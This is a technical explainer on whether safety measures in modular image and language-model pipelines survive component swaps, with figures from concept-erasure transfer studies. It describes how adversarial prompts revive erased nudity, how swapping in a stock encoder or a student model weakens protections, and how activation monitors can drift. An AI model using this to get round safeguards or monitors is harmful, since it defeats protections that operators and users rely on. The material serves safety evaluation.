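# Keeping safety properties intact when components of modular AI pipelines are swapped

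## Modular pipelines, component swaps and where safety measures sit

A modular AI pipeline is a system whose parts sit in separate files, so its owner can replace one part and keep the rest. Many image generators and many systems built around language models work this way. Most developers don't train every part themselves. They take a text encoder from one company and an image decoder from another, train the network in between and publish the result. Other people then compress it, fine-tune it or add their own components.

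Developers can add safety measures to different parts of such a system. They may train the central network to refuse some requests, attach a filter to the output, or install a monitor that reads the network's internal state. They usually test a measure with the parts they have at the time, and changing a part later does not automatically trigger a comparable test. Loading software usually rejects a file with the wrong dimensions, but it will accept one with the right dimensions even if that file undoes a safety measure.

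### One prompt through an image generator

Many current image generators handle a prompt such as "a lighthouse at dusk, in watercolour" with latent diffusion, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021).

A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into embeddings, which are numerical vectors that represent the prompt's meaning.

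The backbone, here a denoising network, does most of the computation. In the original Stable Diffusion, an early and widely copied model of this design, the backbone had about 860 million parameters and the text encoder had 123 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The backbone starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, guided by the embeddings. At each step it predicts what to remove, and a small algorithm called the scheduler sets how much to remove. The backbone works on latents, a compressed form of the image. At a compression factor of 8, a 512-by-512-pixel image becomes a 64-by-64 grid.

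The embeddings enter the backbone through an operation called cross-attention. For each position in the latent grid the backbone computes a query Q, and for each text token a key K and a value V. It then takes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of the key vectors. The result is a weighted average of the values, in which the tokens whose keys best match the query count most. The backbone obtains K and V by multiplying the embeddings by weight matrices of its own, and it learned those matrices on the output of one particular encoder. Another encoder with vectors of the same length would fit mechanically, though the same numbers could then stand for something else. Newer backbones often process text and image tokens together in a single attention operation, which leaves the dependence on the encoder in place.

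After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into pixels in one pass. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, and the other half compresses images into latents for training. Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder once, separately, and noted that it would work with many backbones.

An output filter may then check the picture before the user gets it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 this filter, called the safety checker, is a component like any other. Hugging Face, the company that runs a large public collection of models called the Hub, lists seven components for that pipeline on its documentation page *Load pipelines*. The text encoder, the backbone, the autoencoder and the safety checker each have their own folder. An operator can run the pipeline without the checker, although Hugging Face strongly recommends keeping it on wherever the public has access.

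Generators from 2026 keep this layout and borrow even more of their components. *Lens* (2026) describes a Microsoft generator that combines a new backbone of 3.8 billion parameters with the language model GPT-OSS as text encoder and the autoencoder from FLUX.2, another image generator. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator with a new backbone of 5 billion parameters, the language model Qwen3.5-9B as text encoder, and the same FLUX.2 autoencoder. Both teams froze the borrowed components, so training did not change their weights.

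Both systems also use a language model first to expand a short request into a detailed prompt. Lens uses GPT-5.5 for this by default and MOSS-Image uses GPT-6. The Lens team notes that users can swap this rewriter without retraining the backbone. The text the encoder receives may therefore differ considerably from what the user typed, and may change again when the rewriter is swapped.

### One request through a language-model system

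Suppose a user uploads a photo of a train ticket and asks an assistant to put the trip in a calendar. The assistant's backbone is a language model, which works on sequences of token vectors, so a vision encoder first turns the photo into feature vectors. A projector then converts these into vectors of the length the language model uses for words.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) connected two ready-made models, the vision encoder CLIP and the language model Vicuna, using a single trainable matrix as the projector. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer projector network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. A text-only system needs neither a vision encoder nor a projector.

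The backbone processes the visual tokens and words as one sequence and produces its answer token by token. An adapter, a small file of weight changes, may give the backbone a company's style or a special skill, and a monitor may run alongside it.

An activation probe is a kind of monitor that needs little extra compute, because it reads activations, the intermediate vectors that the backbone computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes such a probe. It takes activations from a middle layer and reduces them to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting the backbone continue. Google runs such probes in public versions of Gemini.

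The backbone needs a tool to make the calendar entry. It writes a structured call with the date, time and station, and ordinary software executes the call. The outcome is added to the sequence as text, and the backbone can then confirm the entry to the user. The calendar program, its description and the rules about when the assistant may use it are also separate parts.

Components stored in separate files can still depend on each other. The Qwen3-VL team first trained only the projector, with the vision encoder and language model frozen, and then trained all three together on roughly two trillion tokens. The newer Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed text, images and video rather than having vision added later, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). In systems like these, each component's weights have adjusted to the others during training, but the weights of a replacement from elsewhere have not.

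### What counts as a component swap

A component swap changes one part of a pipeline and leaves the rest in place. Most swaps are routine maintenance or customisation. The Hugging Face Hub has labels for the common ones. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a publisher can mark a model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge of a base model, and can point users of an old release to its successor.

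| Kind of swap | What changes |
|---|---|
| Version upgrade | A newer release takes the place of an older one |
| Quantization | The same weights take up fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16 |
| Few-step distillation | A student network that generates in one to four steps replaces a teacher that needs dozens |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on new data alters the part's weights |
| Adapter | A small file of weight changes joins a frozen part |
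| Merge | One set of weights combines those of two or more models |
| Community variant | Someone other than the original developer publishes an altered part, by any of the methods above |

Developers can combine these kinds of swaps freely. One example in Hugging Face's *Quickstart* compresses the backbone and text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image to 4 bits but leaves the autoencoder unchanged. Another adds a community adapter for realistic pictures with one line of code. The company's page on loading pipelines shows how to replace the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL with a community version that is more stable at low numerical precision. Ziv and Sharif note in *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) that developers routinely ship few-step student models as drop-in replacements for their teacher models. People make these changes to gain speed, save memory or change how the images look.

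The most popular kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and learns an addition to it:

W' = W + BA

W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. Because the rank r is small, B and A together hold far fewer numbers than W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8. A square matrix of that width holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original.

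Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Storing a hundred customised versions then takes about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, which is a major reason people share adapters so readily.

B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until it is trained. After training, an operator can keep BA in its own file and swap it for another while the system runs, or merge it into W. Anyone who still has the adapter file can then subtract BA to recover W. An adapter can also be added to any other matrix of the same shape, including the corresponding one in a later release of the model. But BA was trained to correct the old W, so an operator would need to measure its effect on the new one.

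### Four places for a safety measure

A safety intervention is any deliberate measure to prevent, detect or trace harmful output. *GuardPaint* (2026) groups earlier methods for image generators by whether they filter prompts, classify outputs, edit weights, steer generation or align the model's output distribution. Sorting measures by location is more useful to someone about to replace a part, because location determines whether a measure is removed with the old part or stays in place alongside the new one. For a measure in any location, the question to ask is what it assumes about the parts that had no role in its training.

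Many safety measures are stored in a component's weights. Examples include safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse certain requests, and concept erasure, which edits an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen subject, style or kind of content. In the common approach to erasure that Ziv and Sharif describe, the developer compares the backbone's predictions for a prompt that names the concept and for an empty prompt. The difference points towards the concept, and fine-tuning pushes the backbone's prediction the other way. Other erasure methods calculate a change to the layers that bring text into the backbone, without any training. In both cases the measure is a set of altered weights in one file, and replacing that file removes it. Even if the file stays, the edit depends on the text encoder, because it acts on the embeddings that this encoder produces for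 the concept.

A detachable module keeps the safety measure in a file of its own. *Beyond the Safety Tax*, a paper from 2025, offers an example called SafePatch. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) gives the combined prediction at each denoising step as

ε̃ = ε(z, t, c) + S(z, t, c, s)

Here ε is the frozen backbone's prediction for the latent z at step t with prompt embedding c, and S is the module's correction, which also takes a safety instruction s. The correction is meant to be close to zero on harmless prompts. A LoRA adapter can carry safety training in a similar way, and so can a safety vector that is added to another model's weights, such as the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of its unaligned counterpart.

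An owner can move such a module to a new backbone, but the module learned its corrections by training with the old one. Keeping modules separate also creates a practical risk. Hugging Face warns that when several pipelines share components in memory, unloading an adapter from one removes it from the others. This would remove a safety adapter too.

Detectors that read a model's internals change neither its weights nor its prediction. The activation probe in the calendar example is one such detector. For image generators, *InGuard* (2026) proposes an "inner guardrail", which includes a classifier on the prompt embeddings and another on the half-finished latents at a selected step. An outer guardrail checks the typed prompt and the finished picture.

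Detectors that read a network's internal activations can catch a problem before any output exists, and they add little computation. But they depend on exactly how that particular network arranges its activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) describes an "implicit contract" in which anyone who leaves a probe in place during an update relies on the representation it reads staying stable.

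The remaining measures are rules around the system. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 says that classifiers screen a request before it reaches the image model, and a separate reasoning model then checks both the input images and the finished picture. OpenAI kept this monitor in version 2.5, where it can block an input or a finished picture. In a system with tools, a rule might require a person to confirm every payment.

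Such rules operate on text, pixels and tool calls, whose format stays the same when the backbone changes. Duan observes that this makes text guardrails easier to reuse across models, though they have no access to internal states. Such rules also depend on assumptions, though weaker ones. A filter trained on one generator's photographs may do worse on another's drawings, and a rule about payments covers only the tools its writer anticipated.

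The boundaries between the four places are loose. An operator who permanently merges a safety adapter into the backbone turns a detachable module into part of the weights. The reasoning model that guards an image generator is itself a component that gets upgraded.

### Measuring whether a measure survives

Four figures recur in tests of these measures, and an invented example can explain all four. Suppose a company tests its image generator on 1,000 fixed prompts, 200 that it designed to elicit forbidden content and 800 that are harmless.

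A detector marks 40 of the 1,000 images as unsafe, so the unsafe rate is 4%. Of those 40, 30 came from the 200 prompts designed to elicit forbidden content, so the attack success rate is 15%. The other ten came from harmless prompts.

Both rates describe the same generator on the same day, so a rate means little without knowing which prompts were used. The same is true of the detector. Ziv and Sharif, for example, count an image as unsafe when a nudity detector finds at least one explicit body part with a confidence above 0.2. They also report a stricter count, which marks a prompt as unsafe if any of five images generated from it is unsafe.

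The company also has a monitor that gives every request a score. At its current threshold, the monitor flags 160 of the 200 harmful requests, a true-positive rate (also called recall) of 80%. It also flags 8 of the 800 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1%. This pair of rates is the monitor's operating point. A 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore give false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight when they choose a threshold.

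AUROC describes the scores without using a threshold. Pairing each of the 200 harmful requests with each of the 800 harmless ones gives 160,000 pairs. If the harmful request has the higher score in 152,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. A monitor that guessed at random would get 0.5. Since only the order of the scores matters, AUROC can stay at 0.95 while the scores drift away from the old threshold. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which Duan also records (at 1% and 5%), can miss the same drift because the tester sets a new threshold to reach that rate. Duan's third figure, calibration error, can reveal the drift because it compares the scores, read as probabilities, with how often the monitored condition is present.

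A safety measure survives a swap if its measured effect afterwards stays within a stated margin of its effect before. The effect is the difference between the unsafe rates with and without the measure, so the final rate alone can mislead. For example, concept erasure might lower one backbone's unsafe rate from 40% to 5%, and a second backbone with the same erasure might also show 5%. If the second backbone shows 6% without erasure, the measure has contributed almost nothing there. The tester therefore needs the rates with and without the measure for both backbones. The starting rates can easily differ, for instance because few-step students differ in safety from their teachers.

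Saying that a safety property "survives" a component swap has no fixed meaning without a margin for how much worse it may get. Readers could disagree about whether a rise in attack success rate from 15% to 18% is a failure or noise. It may well be noise if the rates were measured on 200 prompts, because a rate of 15% then has an uncertainty of about five percentage points in either direction. Measuring a single rate to within two points would take around 1,200 prompts. A test cannot check a margin narrower than its uncertainty, and staying within a margin chosen after the results are in is weak evidence that the property survived.

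Duan fixed the criteria before the full experiment, counting a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop and a probe that ended below 0.70 as unusable. The analysis included only probes that began at 0.75 or higher, because the performance of a monitor that hardly worked at the start cannot fall much. By these criteria, a fall from 0.99 to 0.93 is a big drop, but the probe's owner might reasonably keep using it.

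## Safety edits placed in the text encoder of an image generator

An image generator's backbone receives a prompt only as the text encoder's embeddings, so a developer can suppress a concept by editing the encoder to change those embeddings, without changing the backbone. If a second generator uses the same encoder, its owner can swap in the edited version, and the edit takes effect there without further training.

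Many image generators share a text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and many of their community variants use the one from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, note that people who train such variants often leave the text encoder fixed, and that the variety of encoders is limited. One edited encoder could therefore be used in many generators. Editing the encoder also takes less compute than editing the backbone, because the encoder is much smaller.

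An edited text encoder produces the same embeddings for a given prompt in every generator. But the backbone that uses these embeddings at each denoising step has different weights in different generators, so the same edit may affect the images differently.

An edit to CLIP can carry over well to an image generator. *CLIPErase* (2024) describes a method that weakens the link in CLIP between a word and the matching pictures. When Stable Diffusion used the edited text encoder, the detection rate for the unwanted object fell from 100% to 2% for apples and from 90% to 8% for bicycles.

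### How HiRM edits the encoder

HiRM, short for High-Level Representation Misdirection, changes only a small part of the encoder. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, started from earlier evidence that the first of CLIP's 12 transformer blocks determines visual attributes such as objects and styles. (A transformer block is an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network.)

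Altering the first block's output directly reduced unsafe images but also damaged ordinary ones. When Lee and colleagues pushed the output towards random vectors for nudity prompts, the unsafe rate on 931 prompts fell from 24.81% to 0.75%. But the CLIP score for ordinary pictures, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, dropped from 0.310 to 0.187, probably because the first block's output holds partial features that many unrelated concepts share.

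HiRM therefore changes weights in the first block but applies the loss at the last one. A training prompt that names the concept, such as "Van Gogh", passes through all 12 blocks. The loss compares the vector that comes out at each token position with a target vector. Its gradient runs back through blocks 2 to 12, whose weights stay frozen, and training updates only the first block's weights, θ₁. The loss is

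L(θ₁) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − c·gₜ‖²

where T is the number of token positions, hₜ is the final block's vector at position t, gₜ is the target for that position and c scales the target.

The HiRM-R version uses random targets. For each position, it draws a vector from a standard normal distribution and scales it to length 1, and c is 500. Training thus pulls the embeddings for "Van Gogh" towards directions unrelated to the painter.

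HiRM-S uses semantic targets, with c equal to 1. The target gₜ is the encoder's vector for a substitute, usually a broader category such as "painting", so the prompt should still yield a sensible picture. Nudity has no obvious substitute, so Lee and colleagues take the difference between the embeddings of prompts with and without nudity as a nudity vector vₜ. They set the target to zₜ − vₜ, where zₜ is the final vector for a nudity prompt. Subtracting vₜ keeps the rest of the prompt's meaning.

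With the loss at the last block, HiRM-R lowered the unsafe rate on the 931 prompts to 2.47% and kept the CLIP score at 0.301. It erased slightly less than the crude edit but did only a small fraction of the damage. Lee and colleagues also used I2P, a public collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images with nudity fell from 17.80% to 0.96% with random targets and to 0.66% with semantic ones.

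No backbone appears anywhere in HiRM's loss. The edit depends on CLIP alone, which makes it a natural candidate for reuse elsewhere.

### Moving an edited encoder between Stable Diffusion models

The standard transfer test predates HiRM and comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024). Their method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between finding prompts that still get past the edit and training the model against them, and uses 243 harmless prompts to help preserve ordinary pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack success rate for nudity was still 64.79% when they applied the method to the backbone, but fell to 21.13% when they applied it to the text encoder. They then put that encoder, without further training, into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two community variants, DreamShaper and Protogen.

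Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with their own method, S-GRACE, in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Like AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE edits the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they report that it takes four minutes, compared with more than 19 hours for AdvUnlearn. The table shows the attack success rates for nudity from both papers, which list the same rates for the unedited encoder.

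| Generator | Unedited encoder | AdvUnlearn encoder | S-GRACE encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (used in training) | 100% | 21.13% | 12.68% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 22.70% |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 23.24% |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 43.97% |

Both edits reduce nudity in all four generators, but by very different amounts. S-GRACE lowers the rate by 87 percentage points on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 73 on version 1.5, 60 on Protogen and 46 on DreamShaper. AdvUnlearn lowers it by 79, 80, 40 and 29 points, in the same order. The size of the drop depends partly on the starting rate. S-GRACE ends at about 23% on both version 1.5 and Protogen, but the drop is smaller on Protogen because it produced less nudity before the edit.

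Yin and colleagues used 142 nudity prompts, so each of these rates is uncertain by up to about eight points either way. Noise could easily explain AdvUnlearn's slightly better rate on version 1.5 than on 1.4, but not the losses on DreamShaper. If a loss of up to ten points is acceptable, AdvUnlearn passes on version 1.5 and fails on both community variants. S-GRACE also fails on both variants, and its 14-point loss on version 1.5 is too close to that limit to judge from 142 prompts.

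These rates come from prompts optimised to bring nudity back, and ordinary prompts would give much lower rates. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, S-GRACE's rate was 2.11% when Yin and colleagues used the same prompts without optimising them. The transfer results have no such figure for DreamShaper or Protogen, so the risk to an ordinary user of those variants is unclear.

A generator that can no longer draw anything would also score well on such a test, but these generators could still draw. Both teams measured FID, which compares the distribution of generated pictures with that of real ones; lower is better. On DreamShaper, FID rose from 23.01 to 27.40 with AdvUnlearn's encoder, a moderate loss of quality, and fell from 21.50 to 20.06 with S-GRACE's. CLIP scores dropped by less than 0.02.

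It is less clear how much of the encoder a developer must edit. Zhang and colleagues found that editing the first layer alone was enough to remove objects and styles, but that editing only the first layers was too weak to remove nudity. HiRM edits only the first block, yet optimised nudity prompts succeeded against it just 22.54% of the time with random targets and 19.01% with semantic ones. These rates are not strictly comparable with AdvUnlearn's, because the attack success rate against the unedited generator was 78.17% in HiRM's test and 100% in AdvUnlearn's.

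Lee and colleagues also tried HiRM-R on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a LoRA adapter added to its backbone to make pictures more attractive. In their sample images, the edited encoder removed dogs and frogs and left cats, rabbits, lakes and the sea recognisable. They report no rates for this test. The adapter was also an easy case, because a general change in visual appeal was unlikely to bring dogs back.

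### Whether erasure in the encoder guarantees erasure everywhere

Fuchi and Takagi make a much stronger claim about transfer. Their method needs four real pictures of the unwanted concept and takes less than ten seconds. It trains the text encoder to make the backbone worse at denoising those pictures when the caption names the concept. Training stops after a few passes, before the encoder changes much. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model they used for training, the average detection rate for ten kinds of object fell from 85% to 2.6%, although golf balls still appeared in 15% of pictures.

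One paper states that once a concept is gone from the encoder, "we can be sure that the concept is also erased" from a model that uses the same encoder. The evidence is a few sample pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 no longer produced Snoopy when it used an encoder with Snoopy erased, and DreamShaper no longer produced the Eiffel Tower when it used an encoder with the tower erased.

DreamShaper is also the generator on which attacks still succeeded 43.97% of the time with S-GRACE and 61.27% with AdvUnlearn. These figures are compatible with the pictures of the missing tower because they come from other edits and harder prompts, and because nudity is a more diffuse concept than a landmark. Lee and colleagues point out that nudity often arises from a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of visible skin. Still, nudity in DreamShaper is a counterexample to any guarantee that covers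 every model. The few-shot result supports only the narrower claim that an edit can remove a well-defined object from a related generator when the prompt names it.

DreamShaper would still draw what the encoder suppresses partly because an encoder edit doesn't remove what the backbone has learned. Yin and colleagues report that a stronger attack brought nudity back in 59.86% of tests despite S-GRACE's edit. The backbone could still draw nudity, and the edit had only made it harder to elicit in the usual way.

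Fine-tuning may then open other routes. If it changes one of the backbone's key matrices for cross-attention from W to W + Δ, the edited embeddings produce

E′(p)(W + Δ) = E′(p)W + E′(p)Δ

AdvUnlearn trained its encoder with the Stable Diffusion 1.4 backbone, which contains W. That training did not limit the second term, because Δ belongs to another generator.

A fine-tuned backbone may also have learned new associations. If its training images often paired words such as "portrait" or "beach" with bare skin, those words alone could produce nudity, and a good erasure method deliberately leaves their embeddings unchanged. A general tendency towards nudity is a less convincing explanation, because DreamShaper's rate with the unedited encoder was lower than that of Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5.

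An edit that depends on the old backbone may transfer less well. AdvUnlearn's erasure loss uses the backbone's predictions. S-GRACE uses the backbone to search for troublesome embeddings, but its erasure loss compares only the outputs of the old and new encoders, and it lost less on both community variants. The methods also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

### Stock encoders and generators with several encoders

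An edited text encoder protects a generator only while it stays installed. Restoring the stock CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 raises the rate from 22.70% back to 95.74%. An operator can do this by accident, for instance by downloading the original pipeline again, and the stock file loads without an error. Ordinary images then match their prompts slightly better, so users have no reason to suspect a problem. An edit in the denoiser would survive this swap. Later fine-tuning can also weaken an erasure, even if nobody replaces the file.

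Many newer generators pose a different difficulty because they use more than one text encoder. Stable Diffusion XL has two and Stable Diffusion 3 has three. Flux also has two, CLIP and T5, and T5 was trained only on text. HiRM edits CLIP in Flux but not T5, so T5 still encodes the entire prompt, including any words that name the erased concept, and passes the result to the backbone.

Lee and colleagues tested HiRM-R on Flux by swapping in the edited CLIP encoder, with no training on Flux. The table compares the share of pictures with nudity on Flux and on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

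| Test prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after | Flux, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Three related sets designed to elicit nudity | 89–96%, then 0–2% | 87–88%, then 38–44% |
| Another set designed to elicit nudity | 67.90%, then 8.00% | 25.40%, then 9.70% |
| I2P | 17.80%, then 0.96% | 4.49%, then 3.23% |

Lee and colleagues describe the result on Flux as a reduction of nearly 50%, which is fair for the prompts designed to elicit nudity, where the rates fell by 49% to 62%. On I2P, which is closer to what people might type, the rate fell by only 28%, compared with 95% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The edit did no measurable harm to ordinary pictures, whose CLIP score stayed at 0.308.

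T5 is an obvious possible cause of the nudity that remains, but Flux also has a very different backbone, and Lee and colleagues did not test T5's contribution separately. One test would be to give T5 a neutral prompt and CLIP the real one, then swap the prompts.

The transfer also depends on the edit. Diff-QuickFix, an earlier method that changes a single matrix in CLIP's first block, barely lowered the I2P rate on Flux, from 4.49% to 4.44%. HiRM worked better when combined with edits to Flux's own backbone. One such edit, EraseAnything, left a rate of 29.47% on one of the sets designed to elicit nudity, and adding HiRM-R lowered it to 3.16%.

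Training the edit on the new generator does not remove the difficulty either. Yin and colleagues trained S-GRACE directly on Stable Diffusion XL but edited only the model's primary CLIP encoder. The nudity rate on I2P fell by about half, from 11.33% to 5.42%. They leave open whether also editing the second encoder would reduce it further.

Some generators from 2026, such as Lens and MOSS-Image, have no CLIP encoder to replace, so a developer would need to make a new edit inside the large language model that encodes the prompt. Fuchi and Takagi suggest that updating the feed-forward layers might erase concepts in other transformer encoders such as T5, but they could not test this.

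## Moving concept erasure to another image backbone

Restoring the stock text encoder doesn't undo a concept erasure stored in the backbone, but replacing the backbone does. The owner can then repeat the erasure on the new backbone or try to transfer the old edit to it. How well either option works depends on how closely the new backbone resembles the old one.

### The ESD loss

Many erasure methods that fine-tune a backbone build on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Their goal was an edited model that makes an image x less likely the better it fits the unwanted concept c:

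P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c | x)^η

Here θ* stands for the original weights, θ for the edited weights and η for the strength of the erasure. With η = 1, an image that fits the label "Van Gogh" with probability 0.9 becomes 90 times less likely relative to one that fits it with probability 0.01.

A backbone doesn't compute these probabilities, but its prediction at each denoising step approximates the gradient of the log probability. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log P(c | x) is then the difference between the prediction for the concept prompt and the prediction for an empty prompt. This leads to the loss

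L_ESD = ‖ v_θ(z, c, t) − [ v_θ*(z, ∅, t) − η ( v_θ*(z, c, t) − v_θ*(z, ∅, t) ) ] ‖²

where z is a noisy latent, t is the denoising step and ∅ is the empty prompt. The term v_θ(z, c, t) is the prediction of the copy in training, and it is the only term that training can change. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the rest. The difference in round brackets is the concept direction, which points from an image without the concept towards one with it. The expression in square brackets is the target. It starts at the frozen model's prediction for an empty prompt and moves η times the concept direction the other way. (Older backbones predict noise, usually written ε. Newer flow-matching backbones predict a velocity v, the direction of the straight line between image and noise.)

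The method needs no images, because the copy of the model being trained generates the noisy latents from the concept prompt. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps on one latent at a time. For art styles, they changed only the cross-attention weights, so that a style disappears when the prompt names it and related styles stay intact. For nudity, they changed the layers outside cross-attention, because nudity should disappear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

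Every term in the loss comes from one backbone, and training produces altered weights for that backbone. A developer who wants the same erasure in another backbone has to train again, once for each concept and each model.

### SPM, an eraser in a separate file

To avoid this repetition, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, put the erasure in a small adapter called SPM, short for concept-SemiPermeable Membrane. In each layer it changes the output from Wx to

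y = Wx + (v_reg · x) v_sig

W is the layer's frozen weight matrix and x is its input. The dot product v_reg · x measures how strongly the input contains a pattern linked to the concept, and the layer adds the correction v_sig scaled by that value. This is a rank-1 LoRA adapter, with v_sig as B and v_reg as A. It increases the model's parameter count by about 0.05%. Ranks of 2, 4 and 8 brought no clear improvement.

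The loss that removes the concept has the same form as ESD's, but training changes only the two vectors in each layer. Lyu and colleagues add an anchoring loss to protect everything else:

L_anc = E_c ‖ ε(x_t, c, t | θ, M) − ε(x_t, c, t | θ) ‖²

M is the adapter, so this loss penalises any difference between the predictions with and without it. The method samples each concept c with probability proportional to (1 − |cos(c, c_tar)|)^α, where c_tar is the unwanted concept. It therefore picks distant concepts more often than near-synonyms. The total loss is L_era + λL_anc, with λ usually set to 1,000.

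When the owner generates an image, another factor, γ, scales the correction according to the prompt. γ is either the similarity between the prompt and the concept's name in CLIP's text space or the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. For "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh", the similarity is only 0.46, but the adapter works at full strength because both parts of the name appear. The adapter has very little effect on unrelated prompts.

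SPM changes other concepts less than ESD does, but it also erases the target concept less. After each method erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the FID between pictures of Mickey Mouse generated before and after erasure was 28 with SPM and 129 with ESD. The CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 74 to 55 with SPM and to 45 with ESD.

### Transfer to community checkpoints

Lyu and colleagues claim that a finished SPM works in most other diffusion models without retraining. They estimate that training one SPM takes 1.2 GPU-hours and one ESD erasure takes 0.7, so ESD would use less compute for a single model. But ESD needs a new run for every model. Erasing 20 concepts from five models and generating a few test images takes about 70 hours with ESD and 25 with SPM.

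Lyu and colleagues trained adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and loaded them into version 1.5 and three popular community variants (Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and DreamShaper). Their evidence that the erasure transfers is a set of sample pictures. In some, a cat disappears as intended, and in others it turns into a person who still has cat ears. They measured an 85.3% drop in detected nudity on the I2P prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but give no such figure for the other four models.

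One failure case suggests that measuring the transfer would show a loss of effectiveness. On community models, the nudity adapter did not clothe the figures until its strength was doubled by hand. Fine-tuning would be expected to weaken the match, because v_reg detects the concept only if the new layer represents it in roughly the same direction as the old one. The prompt-dependent factor γ can't compensate for this, because it depends only on the text.

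The tests of edited text encoders on DreamShaper showed that sample pictures can't measure how large the loss is. *SPEED* (2025) and *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) also use example images to illustrate erasure on community variants. Separately, *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) examines how SPM behaves under later fine-tuning.

*Beyond the Safety Tax* uses "transferable" in a weaker sense. It applies the word to SafePatch after tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, with a new patch trained for each model. These tests are evidence that the training recipe works on different backbones, but an owner with a finished patch would still have to train another one for a new backbone.

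### Few-step students and their teachers

A few-step student often starts as a copy of its teacher and keeps the same architecture, so an owner can swap one for the other without changing the rest of the pipeline. Ziv and Sharif measured how this swap affects the unsafe rate, with and without erasure.

Ziv and Sharif used two teacher-student pairs. The first teacher, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, takes 28 steps, and its student, SD3.5 Turbo, takes four. Turbo was trained to imitate its teacher and to meet an adversarial objective that rewards realistic images. The second teacher, FLUX Dev, takes 50 steps. Ziv and Sharif distilled a four-step student from it and named it FLUX SCFM, after a lighter method that trains a model to cover two small steps in one larger step.

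The test used 1,000 prompts chosen at random from NSFW-56k, a collection more explicit than I2P. Two detectors classified the images: NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and the safety checker from early Stable Diffusion releases, which compares the whole image with a list of unsafe concepts. The rates below are from NudeNet unless stated otherwise.

Without erasure, SD3.5 Turbo had an unsafe rate of 32.32%, compared with 24.32% for its teacher. FLUX SCFM had a rate of 32.82%, compared with 25.62% for its teacher, FLUX Dev. The safety checker also flagged more images from both students than from their teachers. Even if we treat the 1,000 prompts as only 1,000 independent observations, each rate is uncertain by no more than about three percentage points, so noise does not explain the gaps.

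Ziv and Sharif then erased nudity separately from each teacher and each student. They tuned three existing methods for these models: ESD, EraseAnything and UCE. EraseAnything trains a LoRA adapter and targets flow-matching backbones, while UCE calculates a change to the layers that bring in text.

| Erasure method | SD3.5 Large (teacher) | SD3.5 Turbo (student) | FLUX Dev (teacher) | FLUX SCFM (student) |
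|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.32% | 32.32% | 25.62% | 32.82% |
| ESD | 8.22% | 15.04% | 5.72% | 8.42% |
| EraseAnything | 14.80% | 29.92% | 8.16% | 16.28% |
| UCE | 18.50% | 22.54% | 21.08% | 27.80% |

Every student remains less safe than its teacher after the same treatment. Replacing an ESD-treated SD3.5 Large with an ESD-treated Turbo nearly doubles the unsafe rate.

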